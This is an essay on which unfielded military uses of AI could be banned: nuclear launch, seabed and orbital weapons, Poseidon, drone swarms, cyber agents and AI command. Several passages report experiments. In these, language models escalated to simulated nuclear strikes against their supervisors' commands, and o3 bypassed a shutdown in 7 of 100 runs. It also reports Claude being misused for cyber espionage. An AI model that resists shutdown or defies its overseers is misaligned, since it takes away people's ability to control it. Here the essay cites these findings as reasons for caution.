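"A human decides" could be a focal point in Schelling's sense, much as "no gas" was. The rule also doesn't require a definition of AI, because it would forbid launch by a seismometer wired to a radio transmitter as well as by a neural network.

AI control of nuclear launch also resembles a closable domain in terms of presence. Only nine states have nuclear weapons, and the United States and Russia own nearly nine-tenths of the warheads. No civilian industry depends on automated launch, and no armed force is known to rely on modern AI for it. An agreement among a few governments would therefore cover most of the danger, much as the two superpowers could settle whether to allow bombs in orbit.

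Countries without nuclear weapons can do little except ask the nuclear powers to keep AI out of their command systems. Anduiza (2026), in *Latin America's Long Game*, connects the present campaign to the Treaty of Tlatelolco, by which Latin American states began creating a nuclear-free zone in 1967. Those states could close their own territory because they governed it. They now want to exclude AI from the entire nuclear command apparatus, which other governments control and where some nuclear powers already plan to use it.

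Deployment is a more complicated test. Removing human crews from missile silos and submarines would take years of construction, which makes them harder to automate than drones. (Uncrewed craft that carry nuclear warheads are an exception.) But a state could leave every crew in place and automate the launch order. Crews check that an order carries a valid code, but they can't tell from the code whether a president or a program sent it. Deployment would occur when engineers gave a program the ability to issue valid orders. The engineers would know exactly when this happened, but foreign governments would probably not see it.

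### The Soviet Perimeter system

The nearest historical case is a Soviet system called Perimeter, often known in the West as the Dead Hand. Soviet leaders feared that American missiles might kill them before they could order retaliation, so engineers built rockets that carried radio transmitters instead of warheads. If ordinary communication links failed, these rockets would fly across the country and broadcast launch orders to the surviving missile forces. In November 1984 the Soviet military tested the system by using one of these rockets to order the launch of a long-range missile. Perimeter entered service the following year.

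Accounts agree about the rockets but conflict over whether people or the system itself would have launched them. Valery Yarynich, a retired colonel who had worked on Soviet nuclear communications, said that the leadership first had to switch the system on in a crisis. Sensors then had to detect nuclear explosions on Soviet soil, and the links to the General Staff had to be dead. Then a few officers in a deep bunker could decide whether to launch the command rockets. He said the leadership had considered a fully automatic version and rejected it. Varfolomei Korobushin, a former deputy chief of staff of the missile forces, instead described a system that, once activated, could launch without further human involvement.

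Perimeter's present condition is uncertain too. The commander of Russia's missile forces said in 2011 that it was still on duty, and former president Dmitry Medvedev alluded to the Dead Hand in an online threat to the United States in July 2025, but neither explained how the system works now.

If a ban on automated launch had existed in 1985, other governments would have struggled to tell whether the Soviet system Perimeter broke it. The American analyst Bruce Blair described the system publicly only in 1993, and outsiders still can't say with confidence whether officers in a bunker make the final decision to launch.

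The case also makes the rule that "a human decides" look less clear. Even on Korobushin's account, a Soviet leader had to activate the system, which could be called a human decision to retaliate if certain things happened. British prime ministers also give instructions in advance, in sealed letters for submarine commanders to open if the government has been destroyed. But a commander who opens the letter can consider the circumstances before acting, whereas a fully automatic system would act on its sensor readings. A ban would have to require a human decision after the warning arrives.

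### A few minutes to approve

A missile fired from Russia takes about half an hour to reach the United States, and one from a nearby submarine might take less than 15 minutes. Detecting the launch, checking the sensors and contacting the president use up much of that time, so the president might have ten minutes or less to decide.

Suppose a program combined the sensor readings, reported a 97 per cent chance that an attack was under way and recommended one of several prepared strikes. If the president approved the strike four minutes later, the launch would satisfy the Biden–Xi wording. But a president with no other information and no time to ask questions would have little basis for refusing, so the decision, though legally the president's, would provide little human control in practice.

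On 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system indicated that the United States had launched five missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm, partly because he expected a real attack to involve far more missiles. Sunlight reflecting off clouds had triggered the warning. Petrov was a useful check on the system because he had a reason to doubt it and was willing to act on that doubt. A rule that only required a person to approve a launch would not guarantee that the person had such a reason or would act on it.

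The UN resolution's preamble mentions part of this problem, namely shortened response times and automation bias (people's tendency to trust a computer's output too readily). But the resolution sets no minimum time for a decision and no standard for what the person deciding must know.

Fujimoto and Benz cite two experiments on what AI might recommend in such a crisis. In 2024 Rivera and colleagues had five language models, including GPT-4, play national leaders in simulated conflicts. All five tended to escalate, sometimes suddenly, and most occasionally chose violent or nuclear action. In 2025 Xu and colleagues tested 12 newer models and found that some launched simulated nuclear strikes against their supervisors' commands, and that better reasoning did not solve the problem. These were general-purpose models playing roles, and most are now well behind the best. A missile-warning program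 would work quite differently, so we can't infer much from the experiments about how often it would be wrong. They are more relevant to a program that advises leaders on how to respond.

AI could also improve the human decision. If software checked the sensors in one minute instead of four, a president could have three more minutes to think, though government planners might instead use that time to prepare a faster response.

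States could make the rule "a human decides" more specific by also requiring separate evidence of an attack. The United States already tries to confirm an attack with two kinds of sensor, normally satellites that detect the heat of a launch and radars that track the missiles. A government could promise that the two sets of readings would not pass through the same AI system before reaching its leaders, which would give them something to compare the AI's recommendation with. But the longer rule would be much less conspicuous, and just as hard for other states to check.

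### Restraint without inspectors

Lamberth and Scharre expect that an adversary could not see whether a state was keeping to limits on AI in nuclear command, and the obstacles to inspection are probably greater here than for any other military use. Fujimoto and Benz recount that Cold War inspectors could tell a banned Soviet SS-20 missile from a permitted SS-25 by measuring neutrons. AI has no comparable physical signature, so inspectors would have to examine the system that issues launch orders. Every nuclear-armed state guards that system closely because an enemy who understood it might be able to disable it.

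American officials accepted weak verification of the bans on nuclear weapons in orbit and on the seabed partly because one hidden bomb would not change the military balance. That reasoning doesn't apply to automated launch, because a single faulty system could start a nuclear war.

Another argument for accepting a rule nobody can check is that breaking it would be dangerous mainly for the state that did so. A government might hope to gain an advantage by secretly keeping a bomb in orbit, but one that let software launch its missiles would risk starting a war by mistake and suffering the retaliation. It would also give up its leader's most important power. Dodge and Hochberg oppose AI arms control, but they cite a 2025 test that supports caution, in which OpenAI's o3 model bypassed a shutdown in 7 of 100 runs after researchers had told it to allow one. The test was artificial and the model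 is old, but few leaders would accept even a much lower rate of disobedience from a nuclear force.

This kind of restraint would differ from most arms control. Lamberth and Scharre argue that states usually comply because they fear that others will answer a violation in kind, and that a treaty's legal status matters much less. They cite James Morrow's study of 48 wars between 1900 and 1991, which concluded that "unilateral restraint is rare". A state can't answer a violation it doesn't know about, so each nuclear power's restraint would in effect be unilateral. But Morrow studied the laws of war, which armies break to gain an advantage, and his finding may not apply to a rule whose violation mainly endangers the violator.

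A state that fears a disarming first strike, meaning an attack that destroys its nuclear weapons or kills its leaders before they can respond, may worry less about launching by mistake than about failing to launch at all. An enemy may be more tempted to strike first if it believes this would prevent retaliation, and an automatic system could remove that temptation. In 2019 two American defence analysts, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, made a version of this argument for the United States. They proposed an automated response system based on AI because, they argued, new missiles were leaving leaders too little time to respond.

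A North Korean law of September 2022 contains a similar idea. If an attack endangers the command of the country's nuclear forces, a nuclear strike must follow "automatically and immediately" according to a plan decided in advance. "Automatically" may refer to standing orders for officers rather than to a machine. But a country with a small arsenal and one dominant leader has unusually strong reasons to fear a disarming strike.

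Yarynich thought Perimeter had made the Soviet Union less likely to launch in haste. Leaders who trusted it to retaliate after their deaths could wait to see whether a warning was real, whereas leaders without it might feel they had to fire before the missiles arrived. This is a serious argument for assured retaliation, but such retaliation doesn't require full automation. By Yarynich's own account, officers in the bunker still made the choice. Submarines that an enemy can't find provide similar reassurance, and so do commanders with authority to act if the government is destroyed.

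These substitutes should make a ban easier to accept for states that can afford them. But an officer with authority to launch might misuse it, and building quiet submarines takes decades. The United States, Britain and France all have nuclear-armed submarines at sea and have already promised to keep nuclear launch under human control. They would give up the least under a ban, while a state whose weapons and leaders an enemy could destroy in one attack would give up the most.

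Joining a ban would at least make automated launch less useful to a state as a threat. An automatic system can deter an enemy only if the enemy believes it exists, so a state that wanted to deter others would have to announce its violation or let them suspect it. But a state that built the system mainly to reassure its own leaders could keep it secret, as the Soviet Union did.

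## Do any other unfielded military uses of AI resemble one?

An automatic launch system is easy to name in a treaty, but outsiders would find it almost impossible to see. Five other candidates for a ban raise different difficulties: autonomous weapons in remote places, nuclear-armed vehicles without crews, swarms of small drones that hunt people, software agents that attack computer networks, and AI that commands whole forces. Armed forces already have early forms of some of these, so there may be less to ban in advance than the word "unfielded" suggests.

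### The moon, Earth orbit and the ocean floor

An armed robot on the moon would already be illegal, however it worked, because the Outer Space Treaty reserves the moon for peaceful purposes. But this rule applies to the surface. In orbit around the moon or the Earth, the treaty expressly bans only weapons of mass destruction, so a satellite with a conventional weapon would probably be legal.

No government has acknowledged putting a weapon into lunar orbit, and only a handful have sent spacecraft there. A ban on weapons there would cover a clearly defined area and involve few states, and a breach would begin at an identifiable moment, when a weapon entered orbit. States could probably agree to the ban because there is almost nothing to attack from lunar orbit except other spacecraft. For the same reason, it would achieve little for now, though it might matter more if several countries built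 bases on the moon.

It is largely too late to keep conventional weapons out of Earth orbit, given the American announcement of September 2026 and the reported Chinese test. It is also getting harder to say what counts as a weapon. Dinner (2026), in *1 private spacecraft intercepts another on Space Force's groundbreaking 'Victus Haze' mission*, describes an exercise in which the US Space Force completed its first tactical intercept of a target in orbit. Dinner treats a physical engagement as a possible next step, but a craft that can chase down another already has much of what an attacker needs. Close-up pictures may not help to identify a weapon. An image of the satellite Shiyan-33 in Novelly's article on the Chinese test, credited to the company Vantor, has labels for star trackers and the ring that joined the satellite to its rocket, but none for a weapon.

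States might still ban one type of orbital weapon, the missile interceptor. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome* (2026) describes interceptors as satellites that ram ballistic missiles while the missiles' engines are still burning. An intercontinental missile's engines burn for about three to five minutes, which would leave little time for a person to approve each shot. A ban on orbital interceptors would therefore stop a highly autonomous weapon, even if the ban didn't mention autonomy.

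Supporters of such a ban could also use the argument that American officials made about bombs in orbit in 1966, that a violation too small to notice would be too small to matter. A satellite in low orbit soon passes out of range of any given launch site, so a useful defence needs hundreds or thousands of interceptors, and two hidden ones would protect nobody. But an interceptor might also be able to ram a satellite, and one would be enough for that. The United States would also have to give up part of what the Foreign Policy Research Institute calls the signature defence programme of President Trump's second term.

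The ocean floor is more promising, although navies have used autonomous weapons there since the Second World War. Their mines react to a ship's magnetism or sound, and nobody approves the individual target. In 1979 the US Navy introduced CAPTOR, a capsule anchored to the seabed that listened for submarines and released a torpedo when it detected one. The Seabed Treaty allows such weapons because they are conventional. A ban on all seabed weapons would make navies give up mines, which are cheap and can close a strait.

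A depth limit could avoid this problem. Mines are mostly useful in shallow water, and even CAPTOR worked only down to about 900 metres, whereas most of the ocean floor lies below 1,000 metres. States could agree not to put any weapon, or any device that releases one, on the seabed below 1,000 metres, while still allowing sensors and cables, as they did in 1971. A container of torpedoes would break the rule whether a sailor or a program decided when to open it. The 1,000-metre figure is arbitrary, but everyone can measure depth, and a round number stands out among the possible limits.

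States could add the rule to the existing treaty. Lamberth and Scharre observe that arms control often builds on earlier agreements, as the campaign against cluster munitions built on the landmine ban. Under Article VI of the treaty, any party can propose an amendment. The amendment takes effect once a majority of the parties accept it, but only for those that accept it, so a state that wanted deep-sea weapons could stay out.

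The treaty's verification rules also suit uncrewed weapons. Under Article III, any party may observe another's activities on the seabed as long as it doesn't interfere with them. If it still has doubts, the two governments consult, and if that fails, they and other parties try to agree on further steps, which can include an inspection. Under a separate paragraph, a state that finds an object whose owner nobody can identify must ask the governments of the region about it, and may inspect it if they can't trace the owner. The drafters were not thinking of AI, but this rule covers the kind of unmarked, uncrewed object that a navy might well leave on the ocean floor.

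Few states could find such an object, though, and those that did might not be able to tell what it contained. In 2013 the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, began work on containers that would lie on the deep ocean floor for years and release a drone on command. The agency described the payloads as non-lethal, but nobody could confirm that from outside the container. Governments worried about sabotage of cables and pipelines also have a growing reason to keep uncrewed equipment on the seabed. A deep-seabed ban is still the most plausible of the new place-based treaties considered here. Like the 1971 treaty, it would depend on navies not yet wanting much from the area it closed.

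### Poseidon

A rule could also cover a vehicle and its warhead. Russia's Poseidon is a nuclear-powered, nuclear-armed torpedo that could cross an ocean without a crew and explode near an enemy's coast. Its reported range is 10,000 kilometres (Nilsen, 2026, *Russia's doomsday submarine sets sail for the first time*). Travelling that far at 100 kilometres an hour would take more than four days. Poseidon would have to navigate for itself most of the way, since radio signals barely penetrate seawater.

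Russia appears close to fielding Poseidon but does not appear to have done so yet. President Putin said that in a test in October 2025 a submarine had launched it and its reactor had started for the first time. In *Russian nuclear weapons, 2026*, Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026) did not believe it was operational in March 2026, and they give 2027 as the scheduled date for its delivery to the navy. Their table, *Russian nuclear forces, 2026*, does not list it. On 26 July Putin told sailors that the project was in its final stage and moving towards combat duty, according to the Russian state news site Vesti.

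The submarine *Belgorod*, which can reportedly carry six Poseidons, has been in service since 2022. A second, the *Khabarovsk*, first went to sea on 17 August 2026. On 30 October the state news agency Sputnik quoted the head of a Russian naval support group as saying that the *Khabarovsk* would soon join the fleet. Russian officials have reasons to make the Poseidon sound ready, and the navy originally expected the *Khabarovsk* in 2020, so the 2027 date could easily slip too. North Korea has also announced tests of an underwater nuclear drone, the Haeil, but outsiders can't tell whether it works or has a warhead.

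A ban on "uncrewed nuclear vehicles" would be too broad, because it would cover every nuclear missile. Drafters could instead ban nuclear weapons on underwater vehicles above a certain range. Ordinary torpedoes travel some tens of kilometres, while Poseidon would travel thousands. Very few underwater weapons have ranges in between, so negotiators could set the limit at 200 kilometres or 500 without much affecting which weapons the rule covered, as with the altitude at which space begins. They could also ban nuclear weapons on any uncrewed aircraft designed to land, which would not cover cruise missiles.

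Treaties have drawn finer distinctions than these between vehicles. Kristensen and colleagues note that the 1991 START treaty distinguished two versions of the same Russian bomber, the Tu-95MS, because one could carry six cruise missiles and the other 16, ten of them on mounts under the wings. Physical features can change too. Russia is now putting such mounts back on its bombers, but it has to modernise each aircraft in turn.

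Outsiders can also see much of the Poseidon programme. Shipbuilders began work on the submarine *Khabarovsk* in 2014. Russia has a special port facility for the weapon at Severodvinsk and is building another for its Pacific Fleet. Nilsen reports that several military blogs noticed the submarine's first voyage, although neither the shipyard nor Russian state media had announced it. Other governments probably could not see when a crew loaded live weapons, but they could count the submarines able to carry them.

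The best reason to ban these vehicles is that they would make a nuclear crisis harder to understand. In testimony quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *Russia's Nuclear Weapons* (2026), the American general Gregory Guillot warned that Russia's new weapons, "if fielded", would severely challenge the United States' ability to detect an attack and decide how to respond. A vehicle carrying a reactor and a warhead could also go astray with no crew to report the fault, and the government that sent it might have no way to call it back.

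Russia, however, wants Poseidon for a serious purpose, as a second-strike weapon that would hit an enemy after an initial exchange of warheads. Kristensen and colleagues think that Russia's nuclear modernisation partly reflects its leaders' long-held fear that American missile defences will undermine their ability to retaliate. Golden Dome gives them more reason to fear this, and a torpedo would pass underneath it.

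In principle, Russia could give up Poseidon in exchange for the United States giving up the orbital interceptors, since neither weapon is yet in service. But according to the Congressional Research Service, the two governments have not met to discuss future arms control since January 2022, and New START, which limited their long-range nuclear forces, expired in February 2026. Trump has called for a "new, improved, and modernized" treaty, which could include such a trade.

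A ban on these vehicles does better on boundary and visibility than any other militarily significant candidate here. But once Poseidon is on duty, the ban would no longer be preemptive, and Russia would have to dismantle weapons it had spent at least a decade developing. The ban would also restrict AI only incidentally. A human crew would launch Poseidon, so Russia could deploy it and still claim to keep people in control of nuclear weapons. The same kind of ban could also prohibit uncrewed submarines that patrol with nuclear missiles, which would make the question of who decides to launch more pressing.

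### A minimum size for armed drones

Armies already use millions of small armed drones, mostly with one pilot per drone. Nobody appears to have fielded a pilotless swarm of hundreds or thousands of drones that finds and kills people. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in September 2025 that Ukrainian units had used software from a company called Swarmer more than 100 times in combat. The units typically coordinated three drones with it, and some had used as many as eight.

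Lamberth and Scharre raise the idea of banning all armed small drones, whatever their software. As an example, they cite a 2019 proposal by a group of experts, including Scharre, who disagreed about autonomous weapons.

A minimum size for autonomous drones would make mass attacks harder. A lorry with a load of one tonne can carry 1,000 drones that weigh a kilogram each, but only 40 that weigh 25 kilograms. An attacker could still use larger autonomous drones, but killing on the same scale would require many more vehicles, more people and more money. Soldiers could also check compliance during a war by weighing any wrecked drones they find. The 1868 ban on exploding projectiles under 400 grams had a similar logic, because projectiles that small were useful mainly against people.

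A suitable weight limit for drones would be hard to choose. If negotiators set it at one kilogram, manufacturers could build swarms of slightly heavier drones. A limit of 25 kilograms would cover most of the small attack drones that soldiers now rely on.

Ukraine would lose the most under the higher limit. Its defence ministry planned to buy about 4.5 million small piloted drones in 2025. In February of that year, Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, estimated that such tactical drones accounted for 60 to 70 per cent of the Russian equipment damaged or destroyed. Ukraine has fewer soldiers than Russia and has often been short of shells, and drones partly make up for both. Even if Russia gave up its own small drones in return, it would keep its advantage in soldiers and artillery.

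On 1 June 2025 Ukraine attacked five Russian air bases with small drones smuggled close to them in lorries. Kristensen and colleagues report that satellite images show seven destroyed Tu-95 bombers, and that Russia's Tu-160 bombers now appear largely scattered among several bases. A government could see this as a reason to ban small drones, since cheap weapons launched from lorries had destroyed part of a nuclear force, but an army facing a stronger enemy would see a weapon it can't do without. Human pilots controlled many of these drones, so a ban limited to autonomous swarms might not have prevented the attack.

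A size limit therefore solves much of the definition problem but not the presence problem. It also does little about deployment, because a soldier can turn a civilian drone into a weapon in minutes. States seem very unlikely to accept a limit while the war in Ukraine continues, and the armies that have watched it are now buying small drones. A limit might have been feasible around 2010, when few armies depended on these weapons, but few governments then had reason to think they needed one.

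### Agents that attack computer networks

An autonomous offensive cyber agent is a program that finds a weakness in a network, breaks in and chooses its next step without waiting for an operator. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used its Claude model against about 30 organisations. People chose the targets and approved a few important steps, while the model did 80 to 90 per cent of the work. The operation was espionage rather than a destructive attack, and it succeeded in only a small number of cases, but a ban on such agents would now come after their first use.

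Software was selecting its own targets long before that. The worm Stuxnet, which researchers discovered in 2010, spread through computers in Iran, searched for a particular arrangement of industrial controllers, and sabotaged uranium centrifuges where it found one. Its designers had to build the targeting decision into the worm because the plant's network had no connection to the internet.

Cyber agents have no clear boundary between military and civilian use that a treaty could rely on. Companies run similar programs against their own networks to find weaknesses before criminals do. Lamberth and Scharre point out that large general-purpose models have such abilities by default. A model that can find and repair a flaw in a program can usually help someone exploit it. A test differs from an attack because the network's owner agreed to it, which isn't a property of the software.

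Cyber weapons do no better on the other tests. A victim may discover a break-in only months later and be unable to tell which government was responsible, let alone whether a person or a program issued the commands. Companies, criminals, intelligence agencies and hobbyists all have a stake in the technology. Deploying it can require only starting a program on a rented computer. Vaynman and Volpe put cyber weapons in their dead zone, and AI makes the problem worse because an operation needs fewer skilled people, any of whom might reveal it.

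Governments have a selfish reason for restraint, because an agent that spreads by itself may harm its owner. In 2017 Russian military intelligence released the destructive program NotPetya in Ukraine. It spread around the world and caused about $10 billion of damage, some of it to Russian companies. A state might reasonably promise not to release attack software that copies itself without limit.

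Such a promise would be a rule about conduct, and so would a promise to keep cyber agents away from certain targets, such as hospitals or the networks that control nuclear weapons. A list of protected networks would give the rule something like a boundary, but the precedent is discouraging. In July 2015, government experts from 20 countries, including Russia, China and the United States, agreed on a voluntary norm against damaging critical infrastructure. That December, hackers whom the United States later linked to Russian military intelligence cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine. Of the five candidates, cyber agents are the least like a domain that could be closed.

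### AI in command

No government has announced that it lets AI command an army, a fleet or a campaign without human direction. Armies use software to sort intelligence, suggest targets and compare plans, but officers still issue the orders. In June 2024 the *South China Morning Post* reported that researchers at a Chinese military college had built an "AI commander" to replace the human commander in simulated wars. They confined it to the laboratory, and the newspaper noted that China does not allow AI to lead its armed forces.

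Political leaders have good reason to keep humans in command. An army that takes orders from a program might no longer obey the president or the party, which matters at least as much to an authoritarian government as to a democratic one. The understanding between Trump and Xi about human involvement in major military decisions suggests that both governments can accept the general principle. The rule "a human commands" is also short enough to be a focal point for an agreement.

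Command is hard to define. A nuclear launch depends on one decision, whereas a campaign consists of thousands of orders about where to move, what to supply and whom to attack. Nobody wants a general to approve routine orders such as fuel deliveries. Suppose that a program drafts attack orders and an officer approves ten an hour, with time to question each one. As the fighting intensifies, the program drafts 200 an hour, which leaves 18 seconds for each. The officer still commands in law, but at some point between ten and 200 orders an hour the program began to direct the battle, without anyone fielding a new system.

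Foreign governments would see even less of automated command than of a drone's software, because it would run on computers inside a headquarters. They might infer something from how fast an enemy reacted, but a well-trained human staff can also react quickly. An army that feared its enemy had automated command would be tempted to do the same, even if both had promised not to.

States could approach the problem indirectly by limiting large uncrewed warships and bombers. An AI commander of a force with human crews would still depend on people to carry out its orders, and they could question or refuse them. Other governments can count large ships and aircraft, though they would find it harder to tell whether a vessel has a crew. The limit would not cover small drones, which may make up most of an automated army, and navies want uncrewed ships for ordinary reasons such as cost. A shared declaration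 that people will command armed forces is worth having, but it would depend on each leader's wish to stay in charge.

### What the rule attaches to

The table gives a judgement on each candidate, with AI control of nuclear launch for comparison.

| Use | Unfielded in December 2026? | Boundary | Visibility | Presence | Deployment | Closable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Nuclear launch by AI** | Apparently, for modern AI | Fairly clear | Very poor | Nine states, no civilian industry | Clear to engineers, hidden from others | As a promise, without checks |
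| **Weapons on the moon** | Yes | Clear | Good | Almost nobody | Landing | Already closed |
| **Weapons in lunar orbit** | Apparently | Clear edge, though "weapon" is vague | Fair | Very few | Arrival | Yes, at little cost or benefit |
| **Conventional weapons in Earth orbit** | No, though interceptor networks are | Poor, better for interceptors | Mixed | Several military powers and many companies | Hard to separate from testing | Mostly too late |
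| **Weapons on the deep ocean floor** | Apparently | Clear if set by depth | Poor for small objects | Few navies, many cables | Placement | Plausibly |
| **Long-range nuclear torpedoes** | Apparently, but Poseidon is close | Clear if set by range | Good for submarines, poor for loading | Russia, perhaps North Korea | Fairly clear | Technically yes, politically doubtful |
| **Swarms of small anti-personnel drones** | Large swarms only | Clear if set by weight | Good after use | Many armies, above all Ukraine's | Minutes, from civilian parts | Not during the present war |
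| **Autonomous cyber agents** | No | None | Very poor | Almost everyone | Starting a program | No |
| **AI command of whole forces** | Apparently | Vague | Very poor | Few want it, many use its parts | Gradual | No, beyond a declaration |

Unfielded military uses of AI are better candidates for prohibition when the rule can apply to a place, a vehicle or a warhead. Negotiators can then set a limit on depth, range or weight that everyone can measure, and others can sometimes see a physical object arrive. Cyber agents and AI commanders have no comparable physical features, so a treaty would have to describe what the software does or how much a person supervises it.

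Small drones show the limits of this approach, because a rule about a physical object makes a violation easier to define but doesn't make the object less useful. A rule against letting AI decide on a nuclear launch may be easier to sustain, even though outsiders can't see how the decision is made, because few states are involved and every leader has a reason to keep that decision.

A rule that applies regardless of software must also cover weapons under full human control. The deep-seabed rule would ban a torpedo launcher that a sailor operated by cable, and the drone rule would ban the piloted drones that Ukrainian soldiers fly every day. Navies would give up little on the deep ocean floor because they have no such launchers there. The sacrifice is greatest where armies already fight with the human-controlled version, which is also where they are most likely to want the autonomous one.
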